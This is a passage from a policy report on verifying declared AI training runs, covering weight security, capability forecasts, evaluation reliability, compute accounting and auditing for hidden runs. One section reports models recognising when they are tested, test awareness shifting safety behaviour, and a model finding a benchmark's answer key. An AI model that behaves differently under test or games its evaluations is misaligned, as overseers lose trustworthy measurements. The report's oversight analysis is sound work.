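Weights are the worst thing a developer could lose. Anyone who copied the specimen's 2 terabytes of weights would have a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and could remove its safeguards. Shavit points out that people can copy weights without detection and run them on consumer hardware, so the theft would be impossible to undo. Stolen code might do more lasting harm to the company, because a rival could use the methods in it to train the next model as well.

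Sealed access adds to this danger even if the trusted cluster works perfectly. The developer has to keep a large archive of checkpoints, and the last few are worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. It also has to move some of these checkpoints to a place that a foreign government helped to design. The developer's security staff would have good reason to object.

Parameter counts are enough for a domestic regulator that mainly wants to know whether a run crossed a compute threshold, since the regulator can also demand documents, question staff and fine a company that lies. Requiring the company to hand over code and weights would create a serious risk and add little information about compute.

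Rival governments can't rely on those powers. Under a treaty that bans some kinds of training, a cheat's parameter counts would look just like an honest developer's. Of eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include cryptographic proof of training and seven include on-site inspectors. Inspectors can count chips and guard doors, but they can't see which model the chips are training. Harack and colleagues think states could verify some AI agreements with existing hardware. But for agreements about the content of a run, negotiators would need some form of sealed test, and for now they would have to rely on prototypes.

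Developers can prepare for such tests without giving anyone access yet. Shavit suggests that responsible companies publish fingerprints of their training transcripts now and help each other check them. A fingerprint takes up a few dozen bytes and doesn't reveal the weights or code behind it. Baker and colleagues note that if the developer also stores the files securely, a verifier could examine them years later with better methods, which might deter a developer who could cheat without failing today's tests. For the specimen, keeping hourly checkpoints would mean securing thousands of terabytes for years.

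## Should capabilities and evaluation results be declared?

A verifier could confirm every figure on the specimen declaration and still not know what the finished model can do. Before the run, the developer can only forecast the model's capabilities. During the run, the developer can test checkpoints, and afterwards the final model. The form should list forecasts and results separately, because only a result describes a model that already exists, and a verifier with access to that model can repeat the test.

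Belfield proposes an advance notice in which developers would state the forecast in terms of the risk levels that many of them already use in their safety policies. This should add little work, since a company that keeps its Seoul commitments needs such a forecast anyway.

### Forecasting scores from compute

Developers forecast a large model's performance by training a series of small models, testing each one and extending the trend. The usual method has two steps: predict the large model's loss from its compute, then predict its test score from the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and use a single formula:

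−ln(score) = A ÷ C^α

C is the training compute, and A and α are constants that the researchers fit to each test. If α is 0.3, ten times as much compute halves the left-hand side. A score of 50% would then rise to 71%, and to 84% after another tenfold increase.

The Apple researchers fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve tests was 2 percentage points, with an error of 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 points on school maths problems.

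To forecast over an equally short distance, the specimen's developer would first need a trial run of 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 15% of the real run's compute. Developers sometimes extrapolate much further. Krajewski and colleagues describe how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average success on a set of coding problems from models trained with about a thousandth of its compute, though results on individual problems did not always improve with scale.

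Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) are less optimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved predictably on only 18. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, moved erratically, showed no trend or got worse. On one common-sense quiz, scores followed a clear trend in one group's experiments but rose and fell in another group's, which offered fewer answer choices.

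These findings can be reconciled because the Apple team controlled its own training recipe, as a developer does, while Lourie and colleagues compared models that different groups had trained and tested in different ways. A developer can therefore probably forecast its own model's performance better than a verifier working from public data.

Neither method gives good warning of an ability that smaller models lack altogether, because if every small model fails a task, there is no trend to extend. Krajewski and colleagues used only runs that scored at least five points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. This limitation is serious for a government that wants to know when a model will first be able to help design a weapon.

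Forecasts for the whole field have had mixed results. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 existing models. The most accurate method started from a model's release date instead of its compute, perhaps because the date also reflects improvements in training methods. The paper then forecast how well AI agents, which use software tools to work through long tasks, would do by January 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts from a separate survey with what happened.

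| Test | Forecast by Pimpale's team | Survey median | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional hacking competitions (Cybench) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | None | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard maths (FrontierMath) | None | 40% | 40.7% |

Both forecasts were a little high on programming and far too low on hacking, where an underestimate would do a regulator more harm.

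A developer can revise its forecast once training has started. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict 682 real training runs, each from its settings, its code and the first 20% of its curve. On a scale where 0 is no better than repeating the last value and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.66 on smooth loss curves and 0.43 on the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning. No method reliably identified the runs that would later fail. The specimen run reaches 20% on day 18, so the developer could send the verifier a revised forecast with 72 days to go. That forecast would be more reliable about the loss than about any particular ability.

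*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports some success in forecasting when an ability will appear. The researchers studied induction heads, small components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. They found an internal sign that appears before the heads do, and used it to predict when the heads would emerge in each run. The method raised no false alarms in 18 runs where the researchers had blocked the ability. A regulator would need a similar sign for a much broader ability, such as designing a pathogen.

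### What results would add

Most safety rules are about what a model can do, and use compute as a proxy because it is easier to measure. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test how much a new model would widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely. A verifier could not enforce that rule without the test results.

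Evaluation results also show changes in capability that a compute total does not. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 versions of models to estimate the highest score that developers could realistically reach at each level of pre-training compute. On four of six tests, estimates from one period still held for models released in the next, but on competition maths the highest reachable score kept rising. Two developers who each declared 10²⁴ FLOP, a year apart, might therefore have models with similar general knowledge but very different mathematical skill.

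Test results from during the run are also useful because companies promised in the Seoul commitments to continue developing a model only if they judged that the remaining risks would stay below their thresholds. If the specimen's developer tested a checkpoint on day 45 and declared the results, the verifier could ask why it continued training.

### Why a truthful score can mislead

A model's score depends heavily on how hard the testers try. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a few simple tools and measured about 33% on SWE-bench Verified. The best public system using the same model scored 62.2%. A developer who wanted a low score on a dangerous ability could run the test with basic tools and declare the result truthfully.

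Honest developers can also give a model too little to work with. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the model's biology tests, questions a task in which the model had to design RNA sequences. Anthropic allowed it one million tokens, worth about $50, and two hours of tool use. Human experts had two to three hours. The reviewers put the experts' wage at $150 to $250 an hour and estimate that the experts had two to ten times the model's resources. They ask Anthropic to show how the score changes as the model's budget grows.

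Models can also often detect when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The models rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

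That experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they do so unprompted or change their behaviour. Li and colleagues cite separate evidence for both. Anthropic found that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. In several other experiments, strengthening or suppressing the internal patterns linked to test awareness changed models' safety-related behaviour. A tester with access to the weights could suppress those patterns during a capability test to see whether the model scores higher when it doesn't recognise the test.

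Recognizing a test can raise a model's score as well as lower it. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had located the answer key to BrowseComp, a test of web research. A verifier who saw only the final score would have overestimated the model's research skill.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the top score on FrontierMath started at 2%, and the year's result was 40.7%. Cybench went from 35% to 82%, which leaves little room to tell later models apart. If the law fixed the list of tests, developers would soon declare near-perfect scores on most of them. It would be better for the regulator to keep a list that it can update, and to require both old and new tests for a while after each change so that it can still compare models.

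### What makes a score checkable

A verifier can repeat a test only if it knows exactly what the developer did. A usable entry for one of the specimen's results might look like this.

| Detail | Declared value (invented) |
|---|---|
| Model version | Final weights, with their fingerprint |
| Test set | 200 unpublished hacking tasks, third edition |
| Tools and budget | Command line, no internet, 2 million tokens per task |
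| Attempts | One per task, and best of ten |
| Safeguards | Off, and on as released |
| Tester | The developer's own staff, with the date |
| Score with safeguards off | 62% with one attempt, 81% with ten |
| Score with safeguards on | 9% with one attempt |

A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten. On a coding test, Krajewski and colleagues found that extra attempts reduced the failure rate faster for models trained with more compute, so comparing models on single attempts may understate the lead of those trained with more compute.

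The verifier can use the number of tasks to judge how much of a difference to ignore. With 200 tasks, a score of 62% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way from chance alone. If the verifier ran 200 similar tasks and got 57%, it would have no reason to suspect the developer.

Safeguards matter because a company may sell the same weights with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two share one underlying model. Fable is open to anyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations can apply for approval to use Mythos. When Anthropic tested an earlier version, Fable 5, its safeguards detected hacking requests and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 scored far higher on tasks such as writing software that exploits a security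 flaw. An outsider who tested only Fable 5 would have underestimated the underlying model's hacking ability.

A score measured with safeguards on also goes out of date when the company changes the safeguards, even if the weights stay the same. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% so that it would refuse fewer harmless requests. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 capabilities* asks for every score both with and without safeguards, which would also show where the safeguards take effect.

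### Who should run the test

Developers know their own models best and can test them earliest, but they have a stake in some of the results. A company may want its model to score high on programming and low on bioweapons. An outside tester has less reason to prefer a particular result, but usually has less time and less access to the model.

Outside evaluators sometimes agree with the developer. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that METR's findings were consistent with the company's view that the risk was low. The outside review found no sign of a comparable check for biology, although Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to test for other risks. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but complained that it rested on the opinions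 of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom judged how much the model could help with chemical weapons.

Even an agreed measurement may not settle what to do. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), cites a METR estimate that AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. It disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for this risk. Outside testers can provide a measurement, but somebody still has to decide in advance what level is too high.

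An outside tester is most useful for finding out whether a declared score is too low. If the tester uses better tools and gets 75% where the developer declared 62%, the developer has underestimated the model. If the tester gets 55%, that shows little, because the tester may have been worse at using the model. A verifier should therefore treat every declared score for a dangerous ability as a minimum.

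Rival states could run the tests on a trusted cluster, as Baker and colleagues propose, so that the verifier never sees the weights. The test questions must also stay secret, because a developer who saw them could train the next model on the answers, and because questions about pathogens may themselves be dangerous.

A sealed test of this kind works best with fixed questions and automatic marking. It works much less well for finding a model's maximum ability, because testers normally read the model's failures, change the tools and try again. Doing that inside the cluster would let a rival's experts watch the model work for days.

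Practical experience with confidential testing is limited, and Baker and colleagues list pilot programmes among the things still needed. The zero-knowledge proof of a 13-billion-parameter model's predictions, described earlier, hides the weights but covers only fixed passages of text. A simpler arrangement is already used domestically, in which an assessor sees all the unpublished data behind a company's judgement, asks follow-up questions and publishes a conclusion. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed a recent Anthropic risk report in this way, and the Mythos 5.1 reviewers recommend the same approach for major releases. It protects the data from the public but not from the assessor, so it requires more trust than rival states are likely to have.

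### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

Anthropic's November 2026 judgement on Mythos 5.2 shows how little a verifier can learn from a bare result. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons.

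Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 were all below the CB-2 threshold, but it had become less confident about this before it judged Mythos 5.2. It called the decision on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

The evidence included a trial in which people used the model on two research tasks, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Mowshowitz quotes the results from Anthropic's system card:

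- Thirteen of 16 participants in the virus task, and 14 of 16 in the other, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.
- No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model still made frequent errors of judgement, such as overestimating how new an idea was.

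These results support Anthropic's decision. The model saved participants a lot of time without giving them a workable plan. But their opinions about what they could have done alone are weak evidence, because they didn't have to try.

Mowshowitz also thinks that this modest improvement probably did not take the model over the threshold, but asks what higher number would have. Without an answer, a verifier could confirm every figure in the trial and still not know whether the developer had followed its own rule. A declaration should state before the test begins what result would cross the threshold, for example that CB-2 is reached if any team scores 7 out of 10 for feasibility. It should also identify the version of the threshold, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an August update to the threshold for novel weapons.

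Mowshowitz also expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the failings that now hold these models back, and he is not convinced that this method of testing would reveal the resulting jump in capability in advance. The same Risk Report lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its assessment of misaligned models. If the jump came during training, testing checkpoints would help because the developer could find it before release, but such testing would not help if a user discovered a better way to work with a model that was already on sale. Nothing would then prompt a new declaration, because there would have been no new training run. A regulator could cover part of that gap by requiring developers to repeat the most important tests at fixed intervals for as long as a model is available.

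### What results give away

Early results, like the dates and the compute total, are commercially sensitive. A rival who saw a strong programming score from a checkpoint on day 45 would also learn what kind of product was coming. The results become less sensitive once the model is on sale, when developers usually publish their best scores themselves.

Results on dangerous abilities can stay harmful for much longer. A full report might reveal which steps in making a weapon the model can help with, which prompts and tools produced the best answers, and where the safeguards failed. The verifier needs those details to repeat the test, but someone planning an attack could use them as instructions. The Mythos 5.2 figures give an attacker little help, since a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 doesn't reveal what was in the report. A developer has good reason to keep the reports themselves and the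 test questions out of a public filing.

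## Can a verifier detect a false or incomplete declaration?

The figures in a declaration are linked, so a developer who falsifies one usually makes it inconsistent with the others. The table below shows the effect of cutting each of the specimen's figures in turn to 30% of its true value while leaving the rest unchanged. A cut of about that size is needed to make the run look smaller than 10²⁶ FLOP.

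| Figure cut to 30% | False value | What no longer fits |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 30,000 | Hardware method gives 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, architecture method 3.1 × 10²⁶; power comes to 4.7 kilowatts per chip instead of 1.3 to 2.1 |
| Duration | 27 days | Same gap between the methods; the site's meter shows 90 days of heavy use |
| Utilisation | 12% | Same gap; the normal range is 20 to 60% |
| Total compute | 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Both methods give 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
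| Active parameters | 3 × 10¹¹ | Architecture method gives 0.9 × 10²⁶, hardware method 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Training tokens | 1.6 × 10¹³ | Same gap; the list of sources has 2.6 × 10¹³ distinct tokens |
| Electrical power | 42 MW | 0.4 kilowatts per chip, less than half what an H100 needs before cooling |

The table omits the site's address because none of the other figures depends on it. A verifier can check the address only by looking at the site.

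Each of these lies makes the two estimates of compute differ by more than a factor of three, which is more than honest estimates usually differ. A 20% lie would not stand out, because the two estimates often disagree by more than that even when everyone is honest.

### Figures that change together

Belfield's check for whether the dates, compute, data and expected capability are in proportion also covers the finished model. A developer who declares a huge dataset and a long run but expects a weak model would need to explain the mismatch.

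That works against a developer who changes one figure, but not against one who changes several. Only two equations link seven quantities: the compute total, chips, peak speed, time, utilisation, active parameters and tokens. A developer could choose five of them freely, calculate the other two, and submit a consistent form. Expected capability adds only a loose constraint, because models trained with the same compute differ so much in performance and the forecast comes from the same developer.

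The check is still worth making because it takes minutes and catches honest mistakes and careless lies. To catch a careful lie, the verifier needs figures that the developer doesn't control. A datasheet gives the peak speed, an inspector can count the chips, electricity readings show when the chips were busy, and tests of the finished model give a rough estimate of its active parameters. Even with those four figures known, the developer can still declare a false token count and adjust the utilisation to match. Good evidence about either figure would prevent this.

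### A second run on the same chips

Every figure about the declared run could be correct and the developer could still have trained a second model. At full speed, the specimen's chips could perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If they did the declared run and also a secret one of 10²⁶ FLOP, their true utilisation would be:

(3.1 × 10²⁶ + 1.0 × 10²⁶) ÷ (7.8 × 10²⁶) ≈ 53%

A cluster running at 53% utilization could finish the declared 90-day run in the equivalent of 68 days and have 22 days left over. The declared 40% would then be false, but Baker and colleagues note that training commonly reaches about 50%, so neither figure would look odd.

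Nothing else on the form would reveal the second run, because the chip count, address, dates, parameters, tokens and declared total would all be true. The electricity bill is too imprecise to help. Partial re-execution could confirm that the declared training happened, but it could not rule out other training.

The verifier therefore has to know the real utilisation, and the precision it needs depends on the size of run it wants to rule out. Each percentage point of utilisation equals 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the 90 days. An error of 13 points could conceal a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and an error of 1.3 points one of 10²⁵, the EU's threshold. Baker and colleagues mention that Meta's training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. At 40% utilisation that is up to 0.8 points, so ordinary variation could account for much of a 1.3-point error.

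An even larger gap is that the form doesn't cover the rest of the year. If the site kept working at 40% utilisation for the other 275 days, it could perform another 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for about three more runs of the same size. None of this would appear on the form, which describes only one run and can't show that there were no others, however detailed it is.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

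Compute accounting deals with this by covering a whole cluster over a fixed period. The owner assigns every available chip-hour to a logged workload or to idle time, and the verifier checks that the entries are true and add up to the total. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for chips, which are specialised and take up a lot of space, because electricity has too many other uses and data and algorithms are too easy to hide.

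An account of the specimen's site for a year might look like this.

| Use (invented) | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Declared training run | 216 |
| Answering customers | 380 |
| Experiments and smaller training runs | 200 |
| Idle or under repair | 60 |
| Unexplained | 20 |
| **Total available** | **876** |

The unexplained hours are only 2.3% of the total, but at 40% utilisation they would be enough for 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The idle hours would be enough for 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the verifier also needs evidence that those chips were idle. Low power readings would be good evidence, because a working chip draws far more power than an idle one.

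It is harder to establish how much work the busy chips did. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to approach this, which a verifier could partly combine. The simplest is to assume that the developer worked efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × achievable utilisation)

If the verifier thinks 53% was achievable, the specimen's declared run accounts for 163 million chip-hours and leaves 53 million unexplained, which would expose the secret run. But an honest developer who managed only 40% would have the same gap. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what similar clusters have achieved and offering technical help to developers who fall short of it, perhaps with compensation for sharing methods that save money.

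A verifier could also measure the power each chip draws and estimate the number of operations from it. The conversion depends on the type of calculation, the temperature, the clock speed and the wear on the chip. Repeating calculations to save memory could also raise the specimen's total to about 4.2 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly the same as for the declared run plus the secret one. The declaration should therefore state how much calculation the run repeated, which the verifier could confirm by re-running a segment.

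The remaining approach is to compare each chip's pattern of power use or data traffic with the pattern its declared workload should produce. It needs the most detailed measurements. Monitoring every AI chip in the world with its own sensor would require making and installing millions of sensors, although Baker and colleagues would accept one per server rack if the verifier can tolerate larger errors.

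They conclude that sensors outside the chips suit agreements where a small undeclared share of compute is not a major concern. The method also covers only the clusters the verifier knows about, so someone still has to look for undeclared sites.

### Telling training from other work

Training a model leaves different traces from serving customers, because the chips in a large training run calculate and exchange results in step with one another, while customers' requests arrive irregularly and vary in length. Baker and colleagues think measurements as simple as power draw may be enough to distinguish developing a model from running one.

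They also judge this kind of classification too coarse to complete any of their four verification subgoals by itself. It could support a simple claim, such as that a data centre only serves customers, but could not show which model the chips were training. A secret training run beside a declared one would be correctly classified as training, with nothing to show that it was undeclared. Reinforcement learning makes even training and serving customers harder to distinguish, because much of the work in both is generating text.

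Researchers are working on finer measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines a monitor that checks declared work against the electric current supplied to a GPU, both with a complete reference for comparison and with an incomplete or corrupt one. The quality of the reference will probably matter a great deal at a frontier company, where engineers often change the training code and an honestly declared new workload may not resemble last month's.

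Baker and colleagues propose two ways to get a reference pattern. The verifier could run the declared workload on similar chips in a trusted cluster, or the developer could calculate the expected pattern from the code. They list false patterns among the problems researchers still need to assess.

Data traffic between chips contains more information than power draw, but it is harder to collect. Recording all of it would require changes to the hardware that connects the chips. Devices farther from the chips are easier to install but record only part of the traffic. The verifier also needs either unencrypted traffic or the key, and sharing the key could weaken the developer's security.

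Some of the work done on AI chips is not AI. A verifier can start by using common sense to spot implausible claims about this work. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. For a few tasks, such as cryptocurrency mining, the results prove that somebody did the work. For others, the company could run the work on ordinary processors or let the verifier examine the code.

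David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, judges that these tools aren't ready to deploy yet. If so, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. A switched-off site is the easiest kind to account for, since every chip-hour should be idle and the meter should barely move.

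### The proposals of November 2026

Two proposals from November 2026 would have companies regularly report how they use their compute. Both come from people at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants companies to slow the development of more capable AI. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports.

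Auditors would have to establish that the compute they can see is divided as the company reported and that the company has no other compute. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs both checks, including plans that only require approval before a training run, since a company could train without approval on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland reports "medium" confidence in these arguments.

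Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, supply the working details. Each company would log every workload with its GPU-hours, chip type, time window and the person or account responsible. The other fields depend on the kind of work:

- **Research and development:** the code and datasets, with links to any jobs or AI agents that the work started and to the agent that started it.
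- **Answering requests, from customers or staff:** the model, the number of tokens, whether the output feeds into training, and a transcript unless the user has an agreement that the company will not keep one. Staff requests also link to any research jobs they launched.
- **Monitoring:** the model, the number of tokens and a link to the workload it monitors.

A verifier could use such a log to test a training-run declaration directly. It could follow the links from the specimen run's code and data, add up the chip-hours of every connected job, and compare the sum with the declared 216 million. It could also look for large groups of connected jobs that don't belong to any declared run.

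The company would then use AI and human reviewers to sort the workloads, and publish the result. In an invented example from Dean and Larsen, 64% of compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% to serving customers, 2% to customer service that feeds back into training, 4% to safeguards, 4% to other research and 7% to idle chips. The specimen run would be counted in the 64% but not listed separately, so a public report of this kind could accompany a training-run declaration but not replace it.

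Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks. It would explain the method, the ratios for converting different chips into a common unit, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and the estimated error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the category of research that does not make models more capable, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. A mislabelled project using a tenth of that category's compute would have about a 96% chance of being among 30 independent draws. One using a fiftieth would have about a 45% chance in any one report, though its chance of appearing at least once would grow with each report. The auditor would still have to recognise from the description that the label was wrong.

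They want companies to file the reports in documents where a false statement carries a penalty, starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial disclosures. They expect that executives facing liability would order more internal checks. They say this could still leave deception by executives, conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about, and staff who gradually adjust their work to suit the measure without anyone deciding to lie.

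### How much a 6% error could hide

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. This figure is a projection and has not been measured in real audits. In a blog post of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they published relatively quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. The figure is best treated as a target for a pilot audit, in which testers could plant known errors and count how many the auditors find.

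Even if the estimate is right, the size of the company determines whether it is good enough. If the 6% is a share of all available chip-hours, it equals 13 million chip-hours for the specimen's site over 90 days. That is enough for 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation, so the audit could rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP. For a company with about 540,000 such chips, a 6% error would be large enough to hide a run of that size.

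The biggest companies are probably well past that size. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, that would buy about 5 billion chip-hours. Six per cent of that is 300 million, more than the whole specimen run. The true number is lower because some of the money paid for other things, but even 150 million chip-hours would be enough for 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

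One of Larsen and Dean's scenarios caps capability research at 15% of compute. If the 6% error is in percentage points, a company at 21% could appear to comply. That would still be a large cut from the 66% in their example, so the audit would be much better at confirming a general slowdown than at ruling out a single large run.

Spending figures can help reduce the error. If a company spent $10 billion in a quarter but logged only 2 billion chip-hours, it would appear to have paid $5 per chip-hour. If that is more than chip-hours usually cost, the auditor could ask where the rest of the money went. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement because documents can be forged.

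Part of the error comes from deciding what counts as capability research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) write that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect measure. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI. The strictest option is to count everything an AI company does. A verifier looking only for undeclared training runs can avoid much of this argument, because it needs to know only whether the chips trained a large model, whatever the purpose.

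EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's published estimate that safety took about 6% of its research compute from 13 to 20 July, and AI-driven research about 12%. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also said it planned to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

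Even when outside reviewers get such access, readers may not see the evidence for their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. METR could still disclose that there were redactions. A compute auditor should have the same right, since a reader who sees only a percentage can't tell how much evidence supports it.

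Audits of the leading AI companies would also miss most of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. Baker and colleagues would therefore require declarations from the owners of large clusters as well as from the developers who use them. An owner that rents out chips could then report hours of use that the tenant left out.

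### Employees and intelligence agencies

A company writes its own logs, but many of its employees know whether the logs are true. Baker and colleagues found that developers credited 287 people as contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. These lists probably leave out others who could notice an undeclared run, such as data centre maintenance staff.

The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87% with 100 people and 18% with ten. But people don't act independently. A frightened or loyal team may stay silent together, and one report may encourage others.

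An employee whose computer and movements the company may be watching has no safe way to send a message. Baker and colleagues describe how the rules could make reporting easier by requiring the company to send relevant staff on regular visits to an office that the verifier controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the company couldn't tell who had reported something. During the visit, employees would read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work. An engineer might know nothing about a secret run but notice that the declaration lists 100,000 chips for a job that used 75,000.

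Paying whistleblowers can also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded them about $600 million in 2023. Since awards are 10 to 30% of the fines, their tips contributed to at least about $2 billion in fines. A verifier would need to pay only for reports it could confirm, to avoid encouraging false ones.

Interviews can reveal a violation even when nobody intends to report it, but both sides would have to agree beforehand on what the questions could cover, so that the interviews weren't used to collect trade secrets.

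Automation may weaken these methods. If AI agents do most of the engineering, fewer people will know what the chips are doing. Some people will probably still know, including managers, maintenance staff and those who oversee the agents, but ten people can keep a secret much more easily than hundreds can.

National intelligence agencies can gather information without the developer's co-operation. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than discovering them itself. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute. But other countries may not believe a government's accusation without seeing the evidence, and showing it may expose the source. Intelligence is therefore often most useful for deciding where to inspect.

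### From a discrepancy to a finding

Most discrepancies will probably have innocent causes. If one declaration in a hundred were false, and a check flagged 90% of false declarations and 5% of honest ones, only about 15% of flagged declarations would be false. A verifier that treated every flag as proof would mostly accuse honest developers.

Baker and colleagues propose responses of increasing severity. The verifier could ask for an explanation, investigate only the discrepancy, demand more intrusive checks in one place, require a temporary pause at the cluster, or impose a partial penalty. For the specimen's 53 million unexplained chip-hours, it might start by asking for the job logs and the reasons for the low utilisation. If the answers were poor, it could time a segment of the declared training on similar chips. A result close to 40% would support the developer, while one close to 53%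 would justify putting meters on the servers and interviewing the people who run them.

The verifier should also add up unexplained hours across reporting periods. A gap of five million hours in one quarter may be bad bookkeeping, but the same gap every quarter would total 20 million hours in a year, enough for a training run almost three times the EU's compute threshold.

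## How much does declaring cost, and who should see the answers?

Filling in a declaration costs a frontier developer very little. The bigger concerns are what other people might do with the answers and, between rival states, the expense of the equipment for a sealed check.

### The paperwork

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that American companies report every quarter, a plan it later abandoned. It estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting, and it thought that between zero and 15 companies were over its thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's work. At an assumed $200 an hour for lawyers and engineers, each company would spend about $67,000 a year. The specimen's cluster costs $200,000 an hour at the rental price of $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, so a year of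 reporting would cost about the same as 20 minutes of training.

The bureau did not explain how it reached 5,000 hours, and the figure may well be too low. Its open-ended questions make the work hard to predict, and a company would have had to keep filing after its last large run until it had confirmed for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing new to report. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be only about 0.3% of $220 million, the lower estimate of what the specimen run cost.

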